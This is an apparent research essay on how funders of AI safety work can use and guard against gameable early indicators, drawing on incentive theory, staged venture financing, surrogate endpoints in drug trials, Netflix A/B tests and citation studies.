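Suppose the interpretability group will happily work 40 hours a week. It spends t₁ hours testing whether its detector fails on realistic models and t₂ hours writing papers. The funder can't observe the testing. Let the value of the work be √(t₁ × t₂). On a fixed grant, the group splits its time evenly, as the funder wishes, and the value is √(20 × 20) = 20. The funder then adds a bonus for each paper. An hour of writing now pays more than an hour of testing and takes the same effort, so the group moves all its time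 to papers. Even if the bonus raises the total to 60 hours, the value is √(0 × 60) = 0. In this model any bonus, however small, is worse than none. The result doesn't depend on the group being averse to risk, which was the usual explanation for weak incentives.

Real researchers would not stop testing altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the agent gives up only part of the unmeasured work. If the agent is indifferent to risk, the best reward for an extra hour of measured work is

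value of that hour − (unmeasured hours displaced × value of an unmeasured hour).

Suppose an hour of writing is worth 1 and an hour of testing is worth 2. If each extra hour of writing displaces 0.4 hours of testing, the best reward for writing is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best reward is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the funder should discourage papers. But if writing up a result makes it easier to test, the funder should reward a paper at more than its own value. When the grantee dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best reward moves closer to zero.

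Research grants fit the model's main assumptions fairly well. Time spent on one task is usually lost to another, and people who entered AI safety because they worry about the risk will do useful work that nobody counts. But the model has one agent, and the employer decides only how to pay them, whereas a funder also chooses whom to pay. If a funder has more applicants than it can fund and judges them by their past papers, it rewards papers even though no contract mentions a bonus. It can therefore remove this incentive more easily during a grant than at renewal.

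Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A funder might similarly pay an engineering team by results to build a detector, and give a separate group a fixed grant to try to break it.

### How much weight to give a sign

The multitask model leaves open how far a funder should trust an indicator when choosing between grantees. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study that choice directly. Applied to grants, η is the quality of a team's work and γ its skill at raising the indicator without improving the work. The funder gives the indicator a weight β when it decides how much money to award. It observes the score

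x = η + mβγ,

where m is how easy the indicator is to inflate. It then awards βx plus a constant, aiming to match the award to quality as closely as possible. The score reveals quality perfectly if β is zero, since no team bothers to inflate a number that affects nothing. As β rises, differences in gaming skill account for more of the variation in scores.

Frankel and Kartik work through the case in which m is 1 and the two traits vary equally and independently. Quality then accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores. A naive funder studies scores from a time when nothing depended on them, finds that they match quality exactly, and sets the weight β at 1. Teams respond by gaming, and gaming skill now accounts for half of the variation in scores. The funder re-estimates the weight and cuts it to 0.5, which reduces gaming, so the next estimate is 0.8, and the one after that is about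 0.61. The process settles at about 0.68, the only weight that matches the estimate from the scores it produces.

| Rule | Weight on the indicator | Share of variation due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the indicator | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Best rule announced in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Weight that looks right afterwards | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Face value | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

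Taking the indicator at face value is no better here than ignoring it. The best weight is 0.59, below the 0.68 that the funder reaches by repeated correction. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 wastes almost no information, because the funder is already using the scores as well as it can at that point, and it brings a definite gain by reducing gaming.

But the funder must keep to 0.59 even after teams have responded, when the best weight for the scores is 0.74. A grants officer with a strong report will want to use the higher weight, and if teams expect that, they will game the scores accordingly. Competition causes the same problem. Frankel and Kartik argue that a single college among many gains nothing by discounting test scores, since students prepare for the tests anyway. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can probably influence how AI safety groups behave. A small foundation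 whose grantees are mainly trying to impress larger funders can't, so it should use whatever information their reports contain.

The result also requires that teams differ in their ability to game, because if all of them inflated their scores by the same amount, the funder could subtract it. And it requires that gaming skill has little value of its own. In the worked case, if that skill makes up more than about 38% of what the funder wants to reward, the advice reverses, and the best weight is higher than the one the funder would reach by repeated correction. Skill at splitting one result into four papers has no value of its own, but skill at raising uptake may. A team that is good at getting engineers to try its code may be better at getting a sound method into use, so some of its "gaming" is part of the job.

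### Secret, rotating and multiple indicators

Keeping indicators secret, a common suggestion for preventing gaming, addresses only adversarial Goodhart. Luck, extreme selection and the funder's own interventions can distort an indicator even when grantees don't know about it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If the rewards are public, the agent concentrates on the easy task, but a risk-averse agent who doesn't know which task will earn more spreads effort over both. Secrecy therefore reduces gaming but makes the agent's income less certain, and it is better than public rewards only in some settings.

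Researchers who depend on one grant dislike risk, so the assumption holds. But a funder that hides which of two tasks will count still gives them no reason to do a third task that it never measures. If the funder hid whether papers or code requests decide a renewal, the interpretability group would have no more reason to test its detector than before.

Indicators are also hard to keep secret in a small field, because grantees compare notes on who got renewed, and those with friends at the funder find out first. In Frankel and Kartik's model, differences in gaming ability make a score less informative, so an indicator that only some grantees know about could do more damage than a public one. Secrecy can also prevent useful work, since a team unaware that its funder cares about uptake may never call the company that needed its method. Milestones can't be kept secret, because both the funder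 and the grantee have to know them.

Changing the indicator every year helps only if the funder changes it faster than grantees can adjust. Grantees can polish a report in a week but need a year or more to redirect a research programme, so announced changes may hamper honest responses more than gaming. The funder also loses the long records it needs to check early signs against later ones. It might do better to publish a list of five indicators, measure all of them each year, and randomly choose the two that will count. Teams would then have a reason to attend to the whole list, though this adds the risk that Ederer and colleagues describe.

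Using many indicators protects well against luck, but not against a bias they share. If a single indicator reflects quality and chance in equal parts, averaging four whose errors are independent raises quality's share of the variation from 50% to 80%. If the other half is instead a talent for self-promotion that raises all four equally, quality's share stays at 50%. Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that multiple metrics follow "similar dynamics" to one. In the multitask model, an extra indicator is valuable if it captures work that the others miss, such as an outside team's attempt to reproduce a result, whereas another count of papers adds little. Frankel and Kartik suggest shifting weight towards whatever is hardest to manipulate, as when a credit score relies more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on how much of the credit limit is in use this month.

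### Staged grants as an option to stop

A funder can also pay in stages. *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) sets out the standard argument for staging in venture capital, which is that investors who pay in rounds can end a weak venture at each round. The same argument applies to research grants. Suppose a funder makes 1,000 grants of $1 million each, and 5% of them are hits worth $40 million each. If the funder pays every grant in full, it spends $1,000 million and gets 50 hits worth a total of $2,000 million, or $2.00 per dollar spent.

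Suppose instead that the funder pays each team $200,000 at the start and the remaining $800,000 only if the early sign appears. At the original frequencies, 220 teams show the sign, including 30 hits. The funder loses the other 20 hits but saves $800,000 on each of 780 grants, and the yield rises to about $3.20 per dollar. If gaming makes the sign appear in 50% of the projects that are not hits, the funder makes the second payment to 285 more teams whose projects are not hits, and the yield drops to $1.99.

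| | Paid in full | Staged, no gaming | Staged, with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that receive the full $1m | 1,000 | 220 | 505 |
| Total cost | $1,000m | $376m | $604m |
| Hits kept | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Value of hits | $2,000m | $1,200m | $1,200m |
| Value per dollar | $2.00 | $3.19 | $1.99 |

Staging yields more value per dollar but a smaller total surplus. On these 1,000 projects alone, paying in full gives a surplus over cost of $1,000 million, while staging without gaming gives $824 million. The 780 projects without the sign would cost $624 million to finish and contain hits worth $800 million, or $1.28 per dollar. Stopping them makes sense only if the funder can get more than that per dollar elsewhere, for example by starting new projects.

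The loss from gaming depends on which teams do it. In the calculation, three in eight of the failing projects that lacked the sign produce it anyway, and none of the hits that lacked it do. If three in eight of those hits also produced it, the funder would keep 37.5 hits on average instead of 30, and the yield would be $2.46. The advantage of staging therefore disappears only if weak teams are much more inclined to game than strong ones. That may well be true, because weak teams have more to fear from an honest report and less research for gaming to interrupt.

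The sums also depend on two assumptions, that $200,000 buys enough work for the sign to appear and that waiting does no harm. The interpretability group can probably test a first detector within a year, but a theory group may have no results by then. At either group, a good researcher may take a permanent job elsewhere before the funder decides.

### Polishing results to pass a milestone

Grantees have a strong reason to game indicators when the funder can stop funding them. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) show that when a venture capitalist can abandon a project, the entrepreneur is tempted to make short-term results look better than they are. In the 1997 version, they find that the entrepreneur always inflates them under an ordinary mix of debt and equity. They propose using debt that the investor can convert into shares. Inflating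 the results then makes the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the entrepreneur with a smaller part of the company, so a well-designed contract removes the temptation.

Grantees, like founders, may be tempted to inflate milestone results, but convertible securities can't deter them because a research group has no shares to convert. Laux notes that Cornelli and Yosha's model leaves out the founder's private benefit from staying in charge and any choice of how hard to work. A salary and the chance to continue their project are nearly all that researchers have at stake. The nearest equivalent to conversion might be a rule requiring independent replication whenever a team reports passing a milestone. Inflating the result would then also raise the chance of exposure.

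Laux's own remedy is a payment to those whose project the investor stops. In his model, a good project always gives a good interim signal. A bad one does so with probability m, which the founder can raise at an increasing cost. A founder who values continuing at B and would receive Y if the investor stops chooses

m = (1 − a)(B − Y)/k,

where a is the chance that the project is good and k measures how costly it is to manipulate the signal. With the values in Laux's numerical illustration (a = 0.6, B = 2, k = 1.6), half of the bad projects pass if there is no exit payment. With an exit payment of 1.39, about 15% pass, and with a payment of 2 none do, since the founder is then equally happy to stop.

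Founders who are short of money can't offer investors the full exit payment, because the investors would not break even. They offer a smaller payment instead and accept some manipulation. A larger second instalment makes this worse. It raises the cost of backing a bad project but leaves less money for exit payments, so more bad projects get funded.

A philanthropic funder doesn't need to make a profit, so it has more room for exit payments. In the portfolio, paying $100,000 to each of the 780 stopped teams would cost $78 million. If that kept teams from distorting the signs, the yield would be $2.64 per dollar. The payment could rise to about $287,000 before staging was no better than paying in full. Whether such sums would be enough depends on how much a team wants to continue, and some researchers would refuse almost any amount to drop their life's work. A generous exit payment can also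 reward slacking, since a team that does little is more likely to collect it.

Economists disagree on whether staged financing increases manipulation overall. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares two rounds of short-term finance with a single round of long-term finance and finds that total manipulation can be higher or lower. An entrepreneur with long-term finance may still have interim results to misrepresent. Yung (2018) reaches the same conclusion for start-ups and adds that manipulation in early rounds tends to persist. In the 2015 model, measures against fraud have more effect in the first round, which is a reason for a research funder to check the first milestone more carefully than later ones.

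### Early failure and the choice of project

Milestones can do harm even if every report is honest, because they affect what researchers choose to work on. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models an agent who works for two periods and can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but after one success it looks better than the conventional one.

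Suppose the conventional method gives a useful result in half of all years. A new method is equally likely to be strong, succeeding 80% of the time, or weak, succeeding 10% of the time, so its chance of success in the first year is 45%. If it succeeds, it is probably strong, and its chance of success in the second year rises to about 72%. A team that uses the conventional method throughout can expect 1.0 successes over two years. A team that tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the conventional one can expect 0.45 successes in the first year and 0.325 + 0.275 = 0.6 in the second, for a total of 1.05, so the funder wants the team to explore.

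Suppose the funder renews only teams that succeed in the first year. The conventional method gives a 50% chance of renewal and the new one 45%. A team that cares mainly about its next year of salaries picks the conventional method, which is less valuable to the funder. A reward for succeeding in both years encourages the new method instead, because it achieves this 32.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the conventional one.

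In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration pays nothing for early success on its own and rewards success in the second period. An agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract may even pay for early failure, if the new method is so risky that a failure is better evidence of exploring than two successes would be. The employer also has to commit to these terms at the start. A series of short contracts always costs more, and if the new method is demanding enough for the agent, no such series will get the agent to try it. By this reasoning, a three-year grant with terms fixed in advance is better for exploratory work than three one-year grants with uncertain renewal.

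In the staged portfolio, a move towards safer projects could cancel the gain from staging even if no team games the milestones. Suppose milestones lead teams to choose projects that produce fewer hits, while the sign still appears in 60% of hits and 20% of other projects. If hits fall from 50 to about 31 per 1,000 grants, the return with staging falls back to $2.00 per dollar.

Manso's analysis still allows funders to stop some grants, because the threat of termination discourages shirking as well as exploring. The threat's net effect depends on how burdensome researchers find the new method compared with the conventional one. If the new method is much more burdensome, the threat pushes them towards the safe choice. It mainly keeps them working if they enjoy novelty and find routine work dull, since they then need little encouragement to explore. Many scientists probably prefer novelty early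 in their careers but find new methods much more burdensome once they have staff to pay.

The model also assumes that the employer can't see which method the agent uses, which is only partly true of research grants. A funder reads the proposal and can ask for something new, but it can't easily tell whether the team is pursuing the risky idea it proposed or working on something safer.

In the model, tolerance of failure also extends to the agent, who drops the new method after an early failure, returns to the conventional one and can still earn a reward. A funder could likewise end a failed line of work and keep paying the team to try something else. This would save less money than ending the grant, but it would remove much of the team's reason to avoid risky work. The reward for late success is harder to copy because no one can observe a fall in the risk from AI. The funder would have to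 reward something like a company's continued use of the method three years later, and a team that knew this would have three years to arrange for the company to keep using it.

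## Randomized trials that checked early signs against late results

The strongest evidence on how often early signs mislead funders comes from randomized trials with long follow-up. Because these trials assign treatment at random, the difference between the groups' late results is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's late effect. Researchers can predict that effect from the early measures, without using the late results, and then compare the prediction with the estimate.

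Randomized trials that check early signs against late results are rare outside medicine. Chen and Ritzwoller cite a review of randomized trials in development economics, where only a small proportion of the trials measured long-term effects. In a second review, of early childhood programmes, they found only one randomized evaluation with long-term results on employment.

### A heart drug that improved the sign and raised deaths

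People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many premature beats. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats but didn't know whether the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Each patient first tried up to three drugs while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only these patients entered the main trial, which made the test favorable to suppression as a surrogate for survival. They were randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

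The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data in April 1989 and was surprised by the results, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators stopped giving both drugs and continued with the third drug. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarized the final analysis, in which 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

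The early sign still predicted which patients were at risk. Researchers later compared 1,778 patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, and about a third fewer after adjustment for age, heart function and other differences. A doctor could use the response to the drug to identify patients in less danger, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that the drug was protecting them.

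### Surrogates that predict for patients but not for drugs

The arrhythmia trial is famous because it went badly, so it can't show how often surrogates fail. Cancer research provides a broader sample. Its two most common surrogates are the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies).

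*Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* describes two tests for a surrogate, an early measure used in place of survival. The patient-level test checks whether patients who do better on the surrogate live longer. The trial-level test checks whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on survival. Passing the trial-level test is the main requirement for using the surrogate in place of survival. In trials of chemotherapy and targeted drugs, the response rate often tracks progression-free survival closely on both tests, but the trial-level link between either measure and overall survival is usually weak or moderate. An early indicator can therefore closely track the next indicator and still be a poor proxy for the final result.

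How well a surrogate predicts a late result depends on how close it is to that result. *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* compares several measures across 32 trials of treatments for advanced liver cancer. The response rate accounted for 27% of the variation in survival effects, and the effect on progression-free survival accounted for 58%. The effect on the share of patients alive after one year, which is an early measurement of overall survival itself, accounted for the most, at 65%.

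Even 32 trials leave a lot of doubt about the three liver cancer measures. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a critique of prostate cancer trials, describes the standard used by the German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute counts a surrogate as highly reliable only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the final result is at or above 0.85, and as invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. The intervals for all three liver cancer measures are too wide to meet either condition.

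Early signs track survival somewhat better in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* reports a correlation of 0.80 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on survival in 18 randomized trials. The margin of error runs from 0.64 to 0.91, so this surrogate also falls between the German limits. A treatment had to cut the rate of progression or death by more than about 21% before the model predicted any survival gain. This suggests that a funder shouldn't read much into small improvements in an indicator, even a generally valid one.

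People who rely on surrogates often lack such figures. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviews selected decisions by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which drugs to pay for. The documents for those decisions included 37 proposed surrogates for cancer drugs but gave a measure of association for only six, three of which came from a single appraisal.

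### Approval first, confirmation later

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant a drug accelerated approval, which lets a company sell the drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. This is a little like a staged grant in which the first milestone is an early sign.

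The confirmatory trials have given mixed results. According to The ASCO Post's *fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years*, which covers research from a 2024 conference, 43% of cancer drugs with accelerated approval had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life within five years. Of the 46 approvals with at least five years of follow-up, 22% had left the market and 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The FDA and companies have become quicker to act on disappointing results, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017.

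A drug can also win full approval without showing that it prolongs life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed a survival gain. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a benefit. One reason is that confirmatory trials often relied on a surrogate too. Citing earlier research, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that this was true of more than half of accelerated approvals. A funder would repeat the mistake if it took a company's interest in a method as an early sign of impact and then checked that sign by counting the method's citations, which are also a proxy.

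These figures make surrogates look somewhat worse than they are, because a drug without a proven survival gain may still have one. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier finding that 86% of surrogate-based approvals from 2008 to 2012 had shown no survival gain after a median of about four and a half years, but that 86% includes drugs whose effect on survival was unknown. The figures also leave out every drug that failed on the surrogate, so they can't be used to estimate how many good drugs companies dropped because tumours didn't shrink. In the invented portfolio of 1,000 grants, the approved drugs correspond to the 220 grants that showed the early sign.

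For a hits-based funder, the most interesting result is that a few approvals accounted for most of the benefit. Naci and colleagues studied 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020 and the roughly 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who got the drugs early. Of these patients, 45% took a drug for a use in which it prolonged life. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, and three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of them.

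The early approvals cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. All 90 approvals had passed the surrogate test, so the test could not distinguish the three big successes from the rest. But requiring survival data first would have delayed those three too. Whether the early approvals were worthwhile depends on how much a year of life is worth and how fast the regulator withdraws approval from drugs that fail.

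### Predicting the effects of social programmes

Counting approvals shows how often a favourable early sign led to a real benefit. Economists have also predicted the size of late effects and compared their predictions with what happened.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index, their method of combining early measures into one prediction, on Greater Avenues to Independence. This Californian programme of the 1980s helped people on welfare find work. The trial in Riverside county randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and records cover both groups for nine years. Using data on 13,725 people in three other counties, the researchers estimated how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment, ignoring who had taken part in the programme there. They then predicted the programme's effect in Riverside without using Riverside's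 late results.

The programme's true effect was a 6.4 percentage point increase in the employment rate, averaged over the nine years. The table compares the index with a simple extrapolation that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Simple extrapolation (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
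| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the large early effect faded over the years. As a result, simple extrapolation after six quarters gave nearly twice the true figure, while the index came within 0.3 points. The index also reduced the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35% compared with waiting the full nine years, because it leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early results.

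The test was easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that the index already uses, which contribute about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the figures imply a predicted effect of about 5.0 points and a true effect of about 5.3, which are still very close.

A more serious problem is that the researchers needed the late results to know that six quarters were enough. Someone who had stopped after two quarters would have predicted about half the true effect. The data also failed a test of comparability, the assumption that the same early results lead to the same late results in both samples. People in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 percentage points lower than people with the same early results elsewhere, a gap too large to put down to chance. The prediction was still accurate, but a funder can't count on that happening again when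 comparability fails.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a similar test on nine trials in poorer countries. The trials covered cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan and other programmes, and followed participants for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues used the control group to estimate how early results related to late ones, then used that relationship to predict the treatment's late effect. Because both samples came from the same population, comparability was much less of a worry than in California.

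The index was still too low on average with every method they tried. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations of the outcome in the control group. The predictions fell short by 0.05 to 0.07, so they captured about half of the effect or less. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. Based on the average slope across the nine trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would lead to a prediction of about 0.09.

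One likely reason is that the surveys missed some of the ways in which the programmes worked. For example, deworming might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling would miss any effect through social skills. The statistical models also pulled their predictions towards the average, which made the predicted difference between the groups smaller.

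Simple extrapolation from early results can also overstate late effects, as it did in California. In Uganda, the cash grants had clear effects after two and four years, but most had faded by the ninth year. The therapy in Pakistan reduced depression by 39 percentage points after one year and by 5 points after seven.

The researchers' selection method tended to pick two kinds of surrogate. One was an earlier measurement of the final outcome, such as income after four years when the final outcome was income after nine. The other was a step required to reach the final outcome, such as the high school leaving exam for university enrolment. In trials that compared several treatments, the method often picked the same surrogates for each, which gives some hope that an indicator proven on one kind of grant could work for a similar kind.

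Among untreated people, the correlation between late results predicted from the early measures and actual late results ranged from 0.016 to 0.92. Bernard and colleagues found no clear relation between this correlation and the error in the estimated effect.

The type of programme may matter more. The average absolute error was 0.059 standard deviations for simple treatments such as pills or cash, and 0.107 for programmes that had several parts or varied from person to person. With only 16 treatments, the difference could be due to chance, but a research grant resembles the second group more than the first.

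Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true benefit. This holds on average, but relying on it for a single decision is risky. With their preferred method, the errors had a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten predictions would be higher than the truth. The nine trials may also make the method look better than it is, since researchers tend to do long follow-ups of programmes whose early effects were strong and seemed likely to last.

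### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Netflix has a large stock of similar experiments with known results, which economists and doctors usually lack. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in all, to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. Their surrogate index used only early readings of the outcome itself.

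The two sets of data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because most of the changes had no clear effect at either point. About 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive, so someone who never expected a clear effect would have been right about 79% of the time. (The share of inconclusive results was 86.5% with the index. Those two shares would allow at most 92.5% agreement, so the 95% looks slightly generous.)

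Launch decisions are more informative. For every 100 launches that the 63-day data would justify, the two-week index would identify 65, plus about 17 that the longer data would not support. None of the changes it identified for launch turned out to be significantly harmful.

Unlike the drug approvals, this test includes cases where the early sign was absent, so it shows how many successes are lost by deciding early. The 35% loss is close to the 40% in the invented grant portfolio. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed launches, and that shortening experiments from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. They assume that the extra experiments cost little and are as promising as the current ones. A funder that ends projects early can also use the money to start new ones, but good research teams are much harder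 to find than new versions of an algorithm.

Two months is also a short time to call long-term. When Facebook switched off quality filters in an experiment, users were more active after a month but less active after two years, so the change might still have looked like a success on day 63.

### Several measures instead of one

Supporters of indicators reasonably reply to most of these failures that nobody should rely on a single measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this, which is that the more early results researchers include, the more of the treatment's late effect passes through at least one of them. One of the researchers behind the count of cancer approvals similarly told AACR that several endpoints should point in the right direction.

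*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers built a new measure as a weighted sum of several others, using past experiments to set the weights. The new measure led to better decisions than the company's existing one when they compared the two on 123 past experiments. Netflix adopted it and had used it in 257 experiments by the time the paper was written.

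The nine development trials allow a more direct comparison, and in them using several surrogates instead of one reduced the typical total error by less than a tenth. With the single best surrogate, the average bias was −0.059 standard deviations and the typical total error was 0.110. Using all the surrogates in an ordinary regression reduced these to −0.049 and 0.105, and the researchers' own selection method brought the total error down to 0.102. The surrogates in a trial usually come from the same surveys, so they probably share many of the same gaps.

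Tracking more signs would not have prevented the arrhythmia deaths either. Fainting, heart failure and several other nonlethal problems were about equally common with the drugs and with placebo. A doctor who added these to the heartbeat readings would have seen one strongly favourable sign and several neutral ones, and might have become more confident in the drugs.

The reply is still right that a funder should prefer several indicators to one, especially if they capture different routes to impact. But Netflix could use past experiments to learn how much weight to give each measure. A funder of AI safety research would have to set the weights by judgement and might give the most weight to whatever is easiest to count.

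### From trials to research grants

The successful tests had large samples, similar treatments and known late results. Coefficient Giving made 200 or more technical safety grants in 2025, about as many as there were Netflix experiments, but each Netflix experiment compares large random groups of people on the same outcome. A grant usually goes to one team, and different teams' outputs, such as a detector and a theorem, have little in common.

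Sigerson and colleagues list situations in which industry experts expect an early reading of the outcome to be a poor proxy. Three of these situations fit research grants well: the goal has no obvious short-term version, the outcome is a rare event that happens once, or the product is new or radically different. The first applies to lowering catastrophic risk, which has no early measure equivalent to two weeks of viewing figures.

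Parts of the approach could still work for the earlier links in the chain. Suppose a fellowship has 60 applicants of similar merit for 30 places and chooses among them by lottery. The funder could compare how many in each group have safety jobs after a year, and how many are still doing useful research after five. One such lottery would give a rough estimate of the fellowship's effect on both measures. The funder would need many lotteries, across different fellowships, to learn whether programmes that do more for early hiring also do more for later research. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) develops a method for learning from many past experiments in this way. The answer could remain quite uncertain even after dozens of lotteries, as with the 32 liver cancer trials.

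Funders can apply some of the findings without running a trial. If a funder cares about lasting use by AI companies, the evidence favours counting the companies that still run a method after a year rather than those that asked for the code. The funder should also expect some early gains to fade, and keep following a sample of the projects it drops to see how many later succeed.

Insisting on indicators that have passed such tests is risky because only work with fairly quick results can be tested this way. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation* cites evidence from the economist Eric Budish and others that long delays may already lead scientists to favour treatments they can evaluate with short-run outcomes. A safety funder that insisted on tested indicators would tend to pass over the slow theoretical projects whose value is hardest to see early.

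## Publication and policy records as predictors of later influence

Few randomized trials follow both early and late results, but publication databases do so for millions of papers. They make it possible to compare a paper's citations after two years with its citations after thirty. Because citations aren't randomly assigned, these records can't isolate what a grant caused. They do show how often papers with a promising start go on to have lasting influence, and how much influential work went almost unnoticed at first.

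### Early citations and later ones

Jian Wang (2013), in *Citation time window choice for research impact evaluation*, used the Web of Science database to track citations to journal papers from 1980 over 31 years, excluding self-citations. For each shorter window, he calculated the correlation between a paper's citations so far and its 31-year total. Some correlation is automatic, because the total includes the early years. The correlation was lower among highly cited papers, which matters to a hits-based funder. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect, since correlations tend to shrink within any group chosen from one end of a scale. But a funder choosing among strong research groups also faces a narrow range.

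An early lead in citations can also grow by itself, because researchers find papers in other papers' reference lists. If two papers are equally good, the one that gets its first ten citations sooner may end up with far more. Early counts could then predict later counts well even if neither measures quality well.

Early citation counts undervalue novel research. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used reference lists to measure the novelty of research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. A paper scored higher if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, especially if the two journals came from distant fields. In the long run, highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1% most cited, but they had no such advantage in the first three years. Their citation counts also varied more, so novelty was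 riskier. The extra citations came from outside the paper's own field, and novel papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (a journal's average citations per recent article). A funder that judged these papers by asking specialists in the same field, or by looking at where they were published, would therefore have undervalued them too.

The measure misses some kinds of novelty, because a paper with a new idea and an ordinary reference list counts as conventional. The later outcome is also measured in citations, so the study shows that short citation windows undervalue novel work compared with long ones, which may also be flawed.

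Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that researchers ignored for years and then suddenly took up. Earlier studies had set arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how loudly it must wake. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the real history fell below the line:

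B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)),

where c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, ℓ(t) is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then 50 in year 10, the line rises by 5 a year and B is 5 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 225. If its citations climb steadily by 5 a year to the same peak, B is zero.

One study found that citation delays vary continuously, with no sharp boundary between ordinary papers and "sleepers", which gain attention long after publication. Among the most extreme cases was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing data with many variables, which became widely cited about a century later. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement was not widely cited until the 1990s. Many sleepers gained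 attention in a different discipline from the one they were written for.

A funder worried about AI in the next ten or twenty years can probably ignore delays of a century, since the work would be picked up too late to help. Delays of four to ten years matter more. Suppose that 100 grants will each produce a paper that is among the most cited after fifteen years, and that 40 of these papers take a novel approach. If a three-year citation count identifies 70% of the conventional hits and 25% of the novel ones, a funder that uses it to decide renewals keeps 42 conventional hits and 10 novel ones, and the novel share falls from 40% to 19%. These rates are invented, but any gap in the same direction reduces the share of novel work, and teams that notice who gets renewed will reduce it further, as Manso's model predicts.

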